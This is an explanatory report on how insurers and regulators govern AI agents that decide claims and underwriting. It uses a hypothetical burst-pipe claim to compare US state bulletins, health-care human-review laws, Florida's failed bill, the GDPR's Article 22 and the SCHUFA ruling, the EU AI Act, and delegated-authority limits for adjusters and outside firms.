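# Governing AI agents that make insurance decisions: decision rights, override rights and audit trails

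## What is an agentic decision system in insurance?

An insurer collects premiums from many people and pays the few who suffer a loss. Much of its work consists of deciding who gets cover, at what price, and who gets paid. Underwriters decide whether to accept a risk and on what terms. Actuaries set the prices, usually as formulas that apply to every customer of a certain kind. When a customer makes a claim, a claims adjuster reads the policy, looks at the damage and works out what the insurer owes, if anything. Health insurers often require doctors to get prior authorisation before giving some treatments, and the insurer's medical reviewers, who are nurses and physicians, decide whether the plan will cover them. Adjusters pass claims they suspect are fraudulent to a special investigation unit, which can hold up payment while it investigates.

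These people have long used software, but a single program can now do more of the work between a customer's request and the insurer's answer, including parts that used to require human judgment. An agentic decision system is a program of this kind that handles decisions like the ones above. It gathers facts, chooses its next step, calls other programs, and reaches an outcome that it either recommends or carries out.

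### Scores, texts and agents

Most of the AI that insurers already know produces a number or text. A fraud model, which regulators call a predictive model, compares a new claim with thousands of old ones and returns a score, such as 12 out of 100. A text generator, such as the model behind ChatGPT, can summarize a contractor's forty-page report in half a page or draft a letter to the customer. Both kinds of program stop once they have produced their output. After that, either a person acts on the output or a fixed rule that a programmer wrote beforehand determines the next step, such as sending claims that score over 80 to the investigators.

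The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators write common standards, defines agentic AI in an August 2026 draft questionnaire for insurers as a system that works towards a goal over several steps without needing a person's input at each one (meeting papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, 2026). Such a system might observe its surroundings, decide what to do next, act, check the result and adjust. It often acts through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to request data or an action from another. An agent's request to another program, such as a policy database or a payment system, is called a tool call.

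The definition lists deciding, acting, observing and adjusting as things an agentic system "could" involve, joins them with "and/or", and sets no minimum. A program that calls five services in a fixed order, then has a language model write the letter, might well qualify. So a reader can't tell from the word "agents" alone how much a company's program chooses.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a rating agency that grades insurers' financial strength, gave the same working group a more practical version on 13 August 2026. He said a predictive system scores, ranks or flags; a generative system makes new content, which can sound confident when it is wrong; and an agent can update a record, route work or move a case forward. The risks accumulate because an agent may use both scores and generated text, and one error can set off others before a person can step in.

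The NAIC draft also classifies AI systems by the human's role in the decision. A system *supports* a decision if it gives someone information without suggesting what to decide, *augments* it if it suggests an answer to the person deciding, and *automates* it if no human intervenes. Under the draft, systems that augment or automate decisions have "direct consumer impact" when their output can affect an outcome such as a premium or a claim denial.

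Using an agent is not the same as automating a decision. A fixed rule that pays every claim under $100 for a cracked phone screen automates a decision without an agent. An agent that researches a liability claim for an hour and gives the adjuster a memo with no recommendation only supports the adjuster's decision.

### A burst pipe, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a pipe bursts in a home, and the owner files a claim online with a description and photographs. The insurer's AI agent must settle the claim according to the policy. It takes the following steps, each of which involves an implicit decision.

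| Step | What the agent does | What the agent decides there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the claim and looks up the policy | That this policy was in force and covers sudden water damage |
| 2 | Sends the photographs to a vendor, whose model returns a repair estimate of $8,400 | That the photographs are good enough, and that nobody needs to visit the house |
| 3 | Asks a second vendor for a fraud score | That the score is low enough to carry on without an investigator |
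| 4 | Applies the policy's mould exclusion and takes off $1,800, leaving $6,600 | That the dark patches are mould, that the exclusion reaches them, and that $1,800 of the estimate belongs to them |
| 5 | Subtracts the $500 deductible, leaving $6,100 | Next to nothing; this is arithmetic |
| 6 | Drafts a letter to the owner | Which reasons to give for the reduction, and how plainly |
| 7 | Asks the payment system for $6,100 | That the case is finished and the money can go |

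Only the fifth step is an ordinary calculation. The second also returns a number, but professionals dispute repair estimates. In Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026), the software company Finch says it compared insurers' estimates with those of public adjusters, who negotiate for policyholders, and found an average difference of nearly 50% in its sample. Finch sells to public adjusters, who have an incentive to estimate high, so that figure probably overstates the problem. Even half that difference would be about $2,100 on this claim, more than the whole mould deduction. The agent may therefore have decided a larger sum by accepting the vendor's $8,400 estimate than by applying the exclusion.

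In the fourth step, the agent interprets a contract clause against the policyholder and puts a dollar amount on that interpretation. This is an adverse decision, meaning one that goes against the customer: a refusal, a reduced payment, a cancellation or a higher price. It is easy to miss because the claim still ends in a payment of about 73% of the estimate, so an insurer that counts claims only as paid or refused will count this one as paid.

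On the NAIC's scale, the system as a whole augments if an adjuster has to accept the $6,100 before it is paid, and automates if nobody does. But the adjuster sees a finished proposal, after steps 1 to 4 have run without anyone monitoring them. The fraud score is harder to classify. A vendor may have built it to inform a human investigator, which would make it support, but here another program reads the score, and the draft defines support as information that goes "to a human".

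### Where insurers stood in late 2026

Reliable counts of the insurers that run such systems are hard to find, and the best-known figures measure something broader. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) brings together four NAIC surveys in which 88% of car insurers (2021), 70% of home insurers (2023), 58% of life insurers (2023) and 84% of health insurers (2025) reported using, planning to use or exploring AI. For claims work, the share was 80% among car insurers and 60% among home insurers, while 54% of health insurers reported the same for claims adjudication. For underwriting, it ranged from 31% of car insurers to 75% of life insurers. Of the 93 health insurers, between 58 and 66 reported using, planning to use or exploring AI for each of several other functions, including prior authorisation. The American Medical Association is particularly worried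 about AI in prior authorisation, because patients might lose care that a reviewing physician would have approved.

We can learn very little about agents from these percentages. They include both companies that use AI and companies that are only considering it. The life and health surveys also counted generalised linear models, a standard statistical method for setting prices, as machine learning. The car survey is five years old. The NAIC's new questionnaire may produce better numbers, but the August draft puts generative and agentic models in a single column, so even complete answers would not separate them.

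Imsirovic told the regulators in August that agentic AI was less widespread than generative AI and "mostly in early pilot stages", and that operational and regulatory worries were holding companies back. Most of the deployments he saw were in lower-stakes roles, such as a chatbot for frequent questions or a research assistant. In underwriting, insurers typically told him either that they did not use AI or that they monitored it. Where AI was used, it usually turned messy documents into structured data. He said AM Best has no official process for gathering this information and that most of it reaches him in conversation, so his account is an informed impression from talking to many insurers.

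At least the technical obstacle to the seventh step of the burst-pipe claim is shrinking. Imsirovic cited work by the UK AI Security Institute with the Bank of England on more than 177,000 agent tools from all industries. The number of servers through which an agent can make a payment had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

Some insurers have agents in live use, and Allianz has described its own in the most detail. Its Project Nemo started in Australia in July 2025 and handles claims for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of a customer in Adelaide who loses AUD 250 of food in a 20-hour outage. A planner agent starts the work while a cyber agent looks after data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent confirms that there was a storm, a fraud agent looks for warning signs and a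 payout agent works out the amount. An audit agent then summarises the other agents' decisions for a person, who makes the payment decision. Allianz states that in Nemo "payout decisions are never automated". The agents take less than five minutes, and Allianz says the system cuts processing and settlement time by 80%.

Nemo therefore works much like the burst-pipe example, with a person at the last step and much less money at stake. Allianz's later account, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, describes the human role slightly differently. Potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, and managers use dashboards to compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes. This may be the same arrangement described differently, or the human role may be narrower.

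The same page reports that Allianz processed 49.7% of German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. The system reads the uploaded invoice, checks fields such as the date and policy number against the policy data, and sends a case to a human expert when it is uncertain. As Allianz describes it, this is a fixed sequence with very little agency, yet it goes further than Nemo in a way customers would notice, because no person decides nearly half the claims. Allianz still calls human-in-the-loop a core principle across all its AI applications, so the phrase can evidently mean either that a person decides each payment or that people monitor a system and can step in. Imsirovic told the regulators that "a human is in the loop" is the most consistent answer he gets when he asks insurers about governance, but this example suggests that the answer is not very informative.

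Lemonade, a New York-based insurer that sells mainly through its app, reports a loss adjustment expense ratio, which is what it spends on handling claims divided by the premiums it has earned. Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025) put the ratio at 7% for the third quarter of 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 Lemonade was reporting a record low of 5%. Rising premiums can lower this ratio even if claims handling doesn't change, so the cost per claim is more informative. In its *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025*, Lemonade reports that the cost of handling a pet claim fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025, and credits the drop largely to AI. These figures don't show whether an agent decides those claims, how many claims software settles alone, or whether it refuses any.

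Hippo, a US home insurer, comes closest to the burst-pipe example. According to Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026), a conversational agent now takes customers' first reports of a loss, and Hippo also uses agentic AI for triage, document review, customer letters and flagging cases for fraud investigators. Based on internal modelling, the company forecasts that its present staff will handle 30 to 35% more claims. Allstate is at an earlier stage. Its customer-service agent, Ask Allstate, already answers inquiries, and a personal assistant that can handle customers' transactions is due early in 2027 (Hemenway, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*, 2026). Allstate wants the assistant to work with customers' own agents, such as Meta's Muse, and Lemonade has also announced support for personal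 agents, so a customer's agent may soon file the burst-pipe claim.

Reports on agents in underwriting are less substantial. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* describes insurers testing agents that read brokers' submissions and flag gaps before a human underwriter makes the final decision, which is a more limited use than the title suggests.

Vendors are more confident. Cytora's chief executive claimed that its deployment at the insurer Zurich proves agentic AI has moved beyond experimentation (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots*). In Claims Journal's September round-up, Cozmo says that an early deployment cut the time for a property damage estimate from one or two days to under ten minutes, and the cost from between $100 and $200 to less than $50. In the same round-up, Shift Technology reports that early adopters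 of its claims product see a 60% automation rate and more than 99% accuracy in assessing claims. Neither Shift figure means much without a definition. The 60% could refer to claims, which would be remarkable, or only to clerical tasks, which would not, and "accurate" could mean that the product agreed with the adjuster or that it was right about the policy.

The contrast is sharpest between two accounts of Allianz businesses. Otera's *Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift*, a vendor's marketing page, describes agents that "execute entire business processes without human intervention", although operators can trace and override any action. In Allianz's own account of Nemo, a person makes every payment decision. Both could be true, since they describe different operations. Allianz's statement about its own process is better evidence than Otera's sales claim, but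 it is not an independent check.

AM Best's remark and the reports of live use conflict less than they first appear to. The agents that named insurers describe mostly answer questions, take in claims, sort them, or prepare small payments for a person to approve. Allianz, Hippo and Allstate do not describe any agent that refuses part of a home claim and pays the rest on its own. "Mostly lower-stakes" therefore fits what insurers themselves report, but "mostly pilots" may already be slightly out of date, because Hippo announced its system a month after Imsirovic spoke.

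The burst-pipe claim is therefore a step or two ahead of what most insurers admit to doing, though Hippo's stated aim is an agentic workforce that supports adjusters from first notice through adjudication and audit. Suppose the homeowner phones about the missing $1,800 and argues that the mould grew because the pipe burst. Whoever takes the call needs to know who allowed the agent to apply that exclusion. That depends on decision rights, the authority an insurer gives in advance to a named person, role or agent to take a given kind of decision within stated limits. The homeowner will also want to know who could have changed the result, before or after the letter and the money went out. A person who replaces an agent's decision in a single case overrides it. If the argument goes further, someone has to be able to show which photographs the first vendor's model received, what score the second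 vendor returned, which clause the agent relied on and how it arrived at $1,800. The two vendors hold some of those records.

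## Who answers for an agent's decision, and which decisions must a person take?

The homeowner who wants the missing $1,800 has a contract with the insurer, and regulators in the United States and Europe hold the insurer responsible for the refusal even if a vendor built the software that made it. They agree much less about whether a person must make that decision. In several US states, a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a clinician makes or reviews the decision, but no state appears to have a similar rule for home claims. European data protection law generally bans important decisions made by software alone, with exceptions that may or may not cover insurers.

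### The insurer's responsibility

US states regulate insurance themselves, and in December 2023 the NAIC adopted a Model Bulletin for them to issue on insurers' use of AI. A bulletin is a letter in which a state's regulator tells companies how existing law applies to them. According to the National Law Review, this one is neither a model law nor a regulation, and it applies only where a state adopts it. The binding rules are in the statutes that each state's version lists, such as those against unfair trade practices. An insurer that ignored the bulletin could expect questions from examiners, but a state could penalize it only under one of those statutes.

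The NAIC (2026) adoption list showed that 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin as of 1 May 2026. Mississippi issued its version on 22 July, bringing the total to at least 25 states. Adoption has slowed, from 21 of these jurisdictions in 2024 to four in 2025, and Mississippi is the only known addition in 2026. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance. Florida is among the states in neither group.

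The versions follow the model closely, so the Mississippi Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2026) is a fair guide to the rest. Whatever tools an insurer uses, its decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". The regulator expects every insurer to have a written program for its AI systems, run by senior managers who answer to the board. The program should cover vendors' systems as well as the insurer's own. Before relying on a vendor's system, the insurer should check that decisions based on it will meet the legal standards that bind the insurer. It should also seek contract terms that give it audit rights and oblige the vendor to cooperate with regulators, but only "where appropriate and available". An insurer that can't get those terms must still meet the standards.

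The bulletin mentions decision rights only briefly. It lists the scope of responsibility and authority, chains of command and "decisional hierarchies" among the matters that an insurer "should consider addressing". An agent that can refuse part of a claim needs a place in that hierarchy, but the insurer chooses the place.

The bulletin doesn't require a person to take any particular decision. The insurer assesses the risk of each system itself and matches its controls to that risk. One of the five factors it should weigh is how much humans are involved in the final decision. Involving an adjuster in the final decision on the burst-pipe claim would therefore justify lighter controls elsewhere than leaving the adjuster out, which gives insurers a reason to overstate what the adjuster does.

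In the bulletin, the risk to be reduced is an "Adverse Consumer Outcome", which covers only decisions that harm a customer in a way that violates the regulator's standards. If the mould exclusion applies, the $1,800 deduction is not an adverse consumer outcome. This definition could mislead an insurer that sets up its controls from the bulletin alone, because the insurer can't know whether a decision meets the standards without checking it. In practice, it has to keep track of every adverse decision, including the lawful ones.

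The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the EU's national insurance supervisors, takes a similar position in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). Insurers are "ultimately responsible" for the AI systems they use, whether developed in-house or with outside providers. They should get enough information from a vendor about what its system can do, what data trained it and where it fails. If the vendor refuses because its methods are trade secrets, the insurer should make up for the missing information with contract clauses, outside audits or its own testing.

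The Opinion creates no new requirements but explains to national supervisors how they should read existing insurance law, mainly the Solvency II Directive on how insurers run their business and the Insurance Distribution Directive on how they treat customers. An insurer first assesses the effect a system could have, then chooses measures in proportion to it. The assessment covers, among other things, how many customers the system affects, how sensitive the data are, how far the system can act by itself and whether the insurance is compulsory. The burst-pipe agent would score high on autonomy and direct effect on customers, although each claim is small.

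EIOPA is also more specific than the US bulletin about one weak point in that claim. It accepts that nobody can fully explain how some image-processing systems reach their outputs. Where the insurer has no suitable alternative, it can compensate with other measures, such as human oversight or better control of the data. The first vendor's photo model is such a system, so an insurer following the Opinion would have good reason to put a person at step 2 as well as at the payment.

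### Refusals of medical care

US lawmakers have gone further in health insurance than in other kinds of insurance to reserve decisions for people. *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (Macasero, 2025) reports that about a quarter of health claims in California were denied in 2024. The state responded with the law named in that title, which took effect in January 2025. Other states followed with laws that sound similar but differ in how much they let an agent decide.

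| Law | In force | Main rule | What an agent may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software must not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity; a physician or other competent clinician decides | Gather and summarise records; probably approve |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | A reviewer must not use an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" | Approve, do clerical work, look for fraud |
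| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software must not deny, delay or modify care, or replace the clinician's role in the decision | Gather and summarise records; probably approve |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | The insurer's medical director must personally review each medical-necessity denial and use independent judgment | Approve, or recommend a denial |

Suppose a doctor requests a knee scan, and an insurer's agent finds no record of the physiotherapy that the insurer's guidelines require first. In Arizona the agent can send the medical director a finding that the scan is unnecessary, with a draft refusal attached. The director must then review the case and, according to Enlyte, a company that serves claims departments, sign the denial. Utah will have a similar rule from January 2027. A person who refuses a treatment request there must use independent medical judgment and can't rely solely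 on "recommendations from any other source", a phrase that the National Law Review takes to include recommendations from AI. The word "solely" makes the rule difficult to apply, because a director who accepts the agent's recommendation after a minute with the patient's chart has relied on the chart as well.

Texas's wording is stricter because it includes "partly". If the agent recommends a refusal and the physician agrees, the automated system has arguably made part of the decision. On that reading, the agent could give the physician the patient's file but not a conclusion. In the NAIC's terms, it could support the physician's decision but not augment it. An insurer would prefer to argue that the physician makes the whole decision and the agent only informs it. The wording allows both readings, so a cautious insurer would keep the agent's opinion out of the file.

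In California and Maryland, the word "delay" causes difficulty for agents. An agent that can't confirm the scan is needed might ask the doctor for more records and put the request on hold until they arrive. The patient then waits because of an assessment of medical necessity made only by software, even though no one has refused the scan. California's law also allows only a clinician to determine medical necessity, which read literally would stop software from approving the scan too. That reading is probably wrong, because the same law regulates what software must base its determinations on, which would be pointless if software could make none. A careful insurer might still want legal advice, since the law firm Taft notes that wilful violations are a crime.

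Many of these rules apply only when the insurer says the care is medically unnecessary. They don't stop an agent from telling a patient that the plan excludes cosmetic surgery, or that her cover ended last month. Lawmakers evidently wanted to protect clinical judgment, which reading a contract doesn't require. But the burst-pipe agent's refusal depends on reading a contract. A legislature that copied Arizona's rule into home insurance would have to decide what replaces medical necessity, or an agent could still refuse a claim under the mould exclusion on its own.

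The newer laws mostly use weaker wording than Texas's. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) includes Alabama's SB 63, under which AI alone can't make a coverage decision and insurers must disclose their use of AI. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* summarises Washington's SB 5395, which allows only licensed clinicians to deny care as medically unnecessary and bars AI from being the sole means of doing so. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the same condition, that insurers can't use AI as the sole basis for denying care. Under a "sole basis" rule, an agent can do nearly all the work as long as a person contributes something.

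An Indiana law from July 2026 comes closest to covering the burst pipe case. According to RISE Health, insurers there can't downcode a claim based on AI alone unless a health professional reviews it. Downcoding means paying a claim as a cheaper service than the one billed, so like the mould deduction, it cuts the payment without refusing the claim.

### Florida's attempt to cover property claims

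Florida came close to a general rule. House Bill 527 covered insurers, workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organisations, so it would have applied to home claims as well as medical ones. It would have required a "qualified human professional" to analyse the facts independently and make every decision to deny all or part of a claim or reduce a payment. Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) defines that professional as someone with authority under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny the claim, so an ordinary claims adjuster would qualify. Because the bill covered parts of claims, it would have applied to the $1,800.

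In December 2025, a Florida House subcommittee unanimously approved the bill on mandatory human review of insurance claim denials. Hospital and doctors' groups supported it and insurance groups opposed it (WUSF, 2025). The full House passed it on 5 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2025), but it died in the Senate's Rules Committee eight days later (Florida Senate, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026). A companion Senate bill died the same day, and an earlier version, *CS/SB 794* (Florida Senate, 2025), had failed the previous June.

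Although Florida's 2025 bill failed, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a group of state lawmakers, based a draft model act on it. The draft requires a qualified person to check the accuracy of the AI's output before refusing any part of a claim (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). Several insurance trade associations objected in a joint letter that one rule can't suit such different kinds of AI and insurance, and that a model law was premature.

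The first objection has some merit. If a person had to review every reduction, an adjuster would have to check a $40 cut to a spoiled-food claim, and the check might cost more than $40. But customers have little reason to fight over $40, so if an agent made the same small mistake on ten thousand claims, perhaps nobody would complain. A human check before payment would be one of the few ways to notice the mistake. Sampled review, where people check a selection of decisions afterwards, could partly address both concerns, but neither Florida's bill nor the NCOIL draft relies on it.

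By December 2026 no US state appeared to have enacted a rule that reserves refusals of home or car claims to a person.

### Automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to all industries, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object. The prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person get a human to intervene, state their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data.

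A company can try to stay outside Article 22 by having a person take the last step. In December 2023 the Court ruled on a similar arrangement involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

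Suppose the second vendor in the burst-pipe claim had returned a fraud score of 85, and the insurer sent every claim scoring over 80 to its investigators and held up payment. Under the ruling, the vendor could be the one making an automated decision, even though it never saw the policy. The case involved two separate companies, but its reasoning fits an insurer's own agent fairly well. If adjusters accept nearly every amount an agent proposes, a court could find that the agent makes the decision and the adjuster's approval is a formality. That extension is an inference, and it is still unclear how much weight an insurer must give an automated output before it is drawing "strongly" on it.

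In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. The contract exception would apply even where a human could have made the decision, which would remove insurers' main difficulty with it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the change would move the law away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have had doubts too, since an early compromise text in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that it would next negotiate with the Parliament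 and the Commission. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a new law.

Britain has already loosened its version of the general ban. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows companies to make significant decisions by software alone, unless the decisions rely on especially sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. Under the Act, a decision is automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so one that an adjuster approves unread is still automated. A British home insurer could therefore let an agent make the mould deduction by itself, as long as the homeowner could have a person review it afterwards.

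The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk. According to EIOPA's summary, the high-risk uses in insurance are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. That summary does not include claims handling, even in health insurance. American legislators worried about health insurers have usually tried to stop software from refusing care, such as a knee scan. The EU will place its heaviest duties, including human oversight under Article 14, on software that prices the patient's policy, while a private insurer's agent that refuses the scan will be subject mainly to Article 22 of the GDPR and ordinary insurance law.

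Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. According to the regulation, late technical standards and slow preparation by member states made compliance harder than expected. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this date covers the list of sensitive uses that includes life and health insurance pricing.

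No such date applies to an agent that handles home claims. The AI Act requires little of the agent's owner beyond telling customers when they are dealing with an AI system and helping staff learn to use it. EIOPA wrote its Opinion for systems like this one.

### The argument over a US model law

US regulators disagree about whether the bulletin is enough. At an NAIC meeting in September 2025, Colorado's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, argued for a model law or regulation that would bind insurers in every state that adopted it, partly because he thought other state or federal bodies would act if insurance regulators didn't. Colorado already has a binding regulation on how life insurers govern their use of outside consumer data, and in October 2025 it extended the regulation to car and health insurers, but not home insurers. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, replied that a law might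 be needed but that regulators should first find out what insurers are doing, Hilton reported.

Ommen was counting on an evaluation tool, a set of questions for examiners to ask insurers. Twelve states tested it between March and September 2026, and the NAIC expected to adopt it that November, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. The NAIC's draft questionnaire doesn't count agents separately, so the evidence may not answer the question for them, which would weaken the case for waiting. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, objected more broadly at the 2025 meeting that AI changes so quickly that people could call any rule premature indefinitely.

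Conway was still pressing for a model law in August 2026, when S&P Global (2026) interviewed him at the NAIC's summer meeting. Some states have since acted on their own. In November, California's insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). In December, Connecticut proposed continuous testing of insurers' AI, along with a way to halt unauthorised actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026).

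The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit state AI laws. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold some grants from states that have them. The White House said it wouldn't target laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers, which might well include insurance rules. According to *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026), by June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, and states had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

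A draft House bill that month would have barred states from regulating the development of AI (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). An insurer that uses an agent to decide claims is mostly not developing AI, so a ban confined to development might not affect the bulletin or the health insurance laws. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 also protects a state's insurance law from being overridden by a federal law, unless the federal law specifically concerns insurance. Congress could still write an AI law that does. Conway's fear of losing authority to federal regulators is therefore plausible, but an executive order alone is unlikely to cause that loss.

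### The burst pipe in Wisconsin and Germany

If the house is in Wisconsin, which adopted the bulletin in March 2025, the insurer can let its agent refuse the $1,800 and pay the $6,100 without a person watching. The insurer must still follow the ordinary rules for claims. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, 2025) lists among these rules the state's standards for investigating and settling claims, which apply whatever methods the insurer used.

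If the dark patches turn out to be old water stains, the decision was inaccurate, and the insurer can't defend itself by blaming the vendor's photo model. It may also have to explain why it never sent anyone to the house. The homeowner's own argument, that the mould grew because the pipe burst, depends on the wording of the policy, and is no stronger or weaker because software applied the exclusion. The commissioner's office can ask during an investigation for the insurer's written AI program and for the checks it made on both vendors before using them. If an adjuster had approved the decision, the office would expect different controls, but the insurer would be just as responsible for the result.

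If the house were in Cologne and the amounts were in euros, the AI Act wouldn't treat the agent as high-risk, so the insurer would look to EIOPA's Opinion and Article 22 of the GDPR. If nobody approved the proposal, the decision would be solely automated. It would also settle how much the insurer pays under a contract, which is very likely a legal effect.

Under an exception in section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, an insurer can decide a claim by software alone if it grants what the customer asked for. If the agent had paid the full €7,900 left after the deductible, no person would have needed to review the decision. But it cut €1,800, so the exception doesn't apply. Section 37 also allows some automated refusals, but only when the insurer is applying binding fee scales for medical treatment.

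The insurer must then rely on the homeowner's explicit consent or show that automation was necessary for the contract. Relying on consent is awkward because the homeowner must be free to refuse it. Necessity is hard to show when the insurer could have passed the file to an adjuster. The Commission's proposal would have removed this difficulty.

The simplest lawful arrangement is probably to split the claim. The agent pays the undisputed €6,100 at once and refers the disputed €1,800 to an adjuster, who looks at the photographs and the exclusion and can decide differently. After the SCHUFA ruling, the adjuster needs enough time and authority to do that. The insurer in Wisconsin could do the same, though no law there requires it.

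## How can an insurer decide what an agent may do alone?

Insurers already set written authority limits on how much of their money each adjuster or underwriter can commit, and they have a longer set of rules for outside firms that sell policies or settle claims in their name. Most of these rules can apply to an AI agent too, but they need some additions because an agent works much faster than an adjuster, can repeat one error across thousands of claims, and has no licence that can be revoked.

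### Limits for employees and outside firms

An employee's limit is usually an amount of money. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Senior Risk/Claims Specialist* job description lets senior claims staff award benefits up to a set payment limit. The *Standard Operating Procedures* of PRISM, an insurance pool for public bodies, let its staff settle a liability claim for up to $750,000 above the share that the member pays itself. California Courts' *Settlement Authority Request SAR Form* (2023) lets the outside claims administrator of the courts' workers' compensation programme approve up to $10,000, a member of the programme up to $100,000, and a panel anything larger. These limits apply to the total new money requested, which makes it harder to stay under a limit by splitting a settlement into parts.

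Some limits depend on the outcome instead. A contract clause collected by Law Insider, apparently from Citizens, Florida's state-backed property insurer, requires a supervisor or manager to approve every letter denying a whole claim before it goes out. So at least one insurer requires a second person to approve a full denial even when a human adjuster made the decision.

The rules are more detailed for outside firms. In the United States, a managing general agent is a firm that underwrites a substantial amount of business for an insurer and may also settle its claims. NAIC's *Managing General Agents Act* (2002) is a model law for these firms, and PropertyCasualty360's *What insurance pros should know about MGA regulation* (2020) reports that most states have adopted a version of it or something similar. Under the model, a written contract must set the firm's maximum yearly premiums, the kinds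 of risk it can accept, the exclusions and the territory. The firm needs the insurer's prior approval to pay a claim above a stated amount, which can't exceed 1% of the insurer's surplus (roughly, what it owns minus what it owes). The firm must send the insurer the file of any claim that involves a coverage dispute, might exceed the firm's authority or has been open for more than six months. It can't appoint another managing general agent. The insurer must inspect the firm's operations on site at least twice a year.

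Lloyd's, the London insurance market, separates the authority to deny claims from the authority to pay them. Insurers can appoint a delegated claims administrator, an outside firm that can accept or deny claims and agree amounts. Lloyd's *Delegated Claims Administrator Register* (2025) tells insurers to consider the firm's financial limit, its authority over denials, its authority over complaints, and the thresholds at which it must refer a case back. A loss adjuster who only investigates and advises doesn't have to register.

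An insurer could apply nearly all of this to the burst-pipe agent by setting a payment limit, giving separate authority for refusals, and listing the events that send a file to a person. A managing general agent would have to send the file to the insurer if the homeowner disputed the mould exclusion, and there is no obvious reason to require less of software. The ban on appointing a sub-agent is also useful. An agent that can hand work to other agents should not be able to give them more authority than it has, or any authority the insurer hasn't approved.

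Agents need more frequent inspections than the twice-yearly ones used for human adjusters. If an adjuster who settles five claims a day misunderstands an exclusion, the mistake can affect at most about 600 claims in six months. An agent that settles a thousand claims a day could exceed that number on its first day. Adjusters in the same department also make different mistakes, and their colleagues notice some of them. Copies of one agent all make the same mistakes, so comparing their decisions won't reveal the errors.

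The penalties don't carry over to AI agents either. A managing general agent can lose its licence for breaking the rules, and it must post a bond of $100,000 to $500,000 to protect the insurer. Both give the firm a reason to respect its limits. Any such consequence for an AI agent's actions has to fall on a person or on the insurer.

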